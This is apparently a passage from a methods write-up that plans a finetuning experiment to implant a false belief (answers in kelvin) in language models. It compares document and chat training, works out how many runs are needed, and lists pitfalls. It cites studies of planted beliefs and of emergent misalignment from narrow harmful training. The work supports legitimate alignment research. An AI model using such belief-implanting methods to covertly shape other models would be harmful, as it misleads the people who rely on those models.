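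Randomly masking the document tokens matches the two models on trained tokens and steps without repeating any chats, but the document model still has far more text to read as context. If that model still does better, the number of trained tokens can't explain its lead. If the lead disappears, quantity is a likely reason, although the random mask also removes most of the training on the important words. A document set that mentions kelvin 10,000 times would have only about 370 trained mentions, so researchers should count trained mentions as well as trained tokens.

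The chosen tokens should stay the same on every pass through the data. Otherwise a second pass would train on a different 4% and nearly double the coverage. Another version could train on 76 consecutive tokens per document. This would be more like a reply, because neighbouring tokens carry overlapping information, while scattered tokens sample the whole document.

### How many training runs?

The log-odds results from Meinke and Evans give a rough idea of how many runs the experiment would need. Their interval was ±0.36 nats over 20 runs. The half-width of a 95% interval is the standard deviation s divided by the square root of the number of runs, times 2.09 for a sample of 20. So

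$$s = \frac{0.36 \times \sqrt{20}}{2.09} \approx 0.77$$

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3 nats between two cells, with a 5% risk of a false positive when there is no difference. The usual formula for the number of runs in each cell is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{2 \times 7.85 \times 0.59}{0.09} \approx 103$$

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. With about 100 runs in each of eight cells, the whole experiment would need more than 800 runs.

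Pairing runs across cells can reduce this number. Paired runs would share a random seed, order of texts and choice of facts, so much of the variation between them would cancel. If their scores have a correlation of r, the required number falls from n to n(1 − r).

| Difference of 0.3 nats to detect | Runs per cell, unpaired | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two individual cells | 103 | 52 | 21 |
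| Between the two masks, averaged over all eight cells | 26 | 13 | 5 |
| Between the mask's effect on descriptions and its effect on demonstrations | 103 | 52 | 21 |

The middle row needs fewer runs because all eight cells contribute to the comparison, four for each mask. The smallest figures are slightly too low because the formula assumes a large sample.

Meinke and Evans used a related method in their experiment on teachers. For each choice of countries, they also trained on a version with the described direction reversed, which helps cancel any tendency the model already had. The Corvin experiment could teach kelvin in half of the runs and Fahrenheit in the other half. The analysis also has to account for the pairing of runs. *Post-Reasoning* gave both sets of models the same seeds but compared them with Welch's t-test, which treats the two sets of runs as independent.

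The estimate of 0.77 comes from small datasets and a 7-billion-parameter model released in 2023, so it may be far off for a new experiment. Halving the standard deviation would cut the number of runs required to a quarter. A pilot with ten runs in each cell would give a better estimate and show how strongly paired runs correlate.

Asking each model more questions does not replace more training runs. With 30 answers to each question, Brazilek and Tidmarsh got a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points for one model's score, but this does not include how much the score would change if they trained the model again.

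The researchers should also choose one main comparison in advance. Testing three factors on three outcomes requires nine tests, and a standard correction (dividing the 5% significance level by nine) would raise the requirement from 103 runs per cell to about 172.

### Mistakes that could look like a real effect

Training on template tokens is one possible source of error. When Slocum and colleagues trained on the short tag before each document instead of masking it, the false belief became weaker, especially on questions about its consequences. The tag was a tiny part of documents that averaged about 500 tokens. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes a similar problem in models whose template has a block for written reasoning. If the training data contain no reasoning, the block is empty, and training on it encourages the model to skip reasoning. Masking the empty block avoids this.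 In a comparison of wrappers, this kind of mistake would affect only the chats.

A missing end marker can make a model keep writing after it has answered. In *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Apollo Research describes models that drifted into random tokens or text resembling web documents. This happened in 2% to 10% of replies from gpt-oss-120b but almost never with Kimi K2.5. Adding end markers to the documents did not fix it. A judge might give such replies a lower score, or a higher one if the trained fact appears in the extra text. The results for each cell should therefore include how often replies fail to end properly.

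Lost abilities can be equally misleading. Google DeepMind's researchers found that training without examples of tool use could make a model worse at using tools, and that its failures could look like refusals on ethical grounds. A model that doesn't give a temperature in kelvin may have lost the ability to convert to kelvin. Asking it directly to convert a temperature from Celsius would test this.

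Truncation mainly affects long documents. If the software cuts every text at a fixed length, documents may lose their last sentences and end markers while short chats stay whole. Keeping all texts well below the limit avoids this. Documents can also be cut off when a language model writes them. For one reader of Apollo Research's post, an output setting stopped documents mid-sentence after 200 to 300 words. Checking the last sentence of each text would catch this.

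Two cells can also average the loss differently. Suppose a batch contains replies of 10 and 90 tokens. Averaging over all tokens gives the short reply 10% of the weight, but averaging within each reply first gives it 50%. Adam can't undo this change in relative weight. When the loss is averaged over all tokens, changing the mask also shifts the weight between texts if their openings vary in length. This effect could be large in the demonstrations used by Baines and colleagues, where the reply made up only about 2% of each text of 300 to 1,200 tokens.

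The test format may favour one side, because questions in a chat template resemble the chat cells and sentences to complete resemble the raw-text cells. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on narrow harmful data. These models behaved more harmfully on test prompts that were closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Apollo Research also got better recall by making documents resemble the test. Every Corvin model should therefore answer each question in both formats, and the researchers should report the distance between the questions and each cell's training texts.

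Several of these mistakes are easy to find before training. Researchers can print a batch with each token beside its mask value and check that the loss includes the first word of the completion and the end marker but excludes role markers and padding. If the researchers' code and the training software both shift the tokens by one place, for example, the loss can omit the first word, which is often where the model has most to learn.

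During training, researchers can record the loss on masked tokens without using it to update the model. In the completion-only cells, the loss on the openings should fall much less than in the full-sequence cells. If it falls just as fast, the mask probably isn't working.
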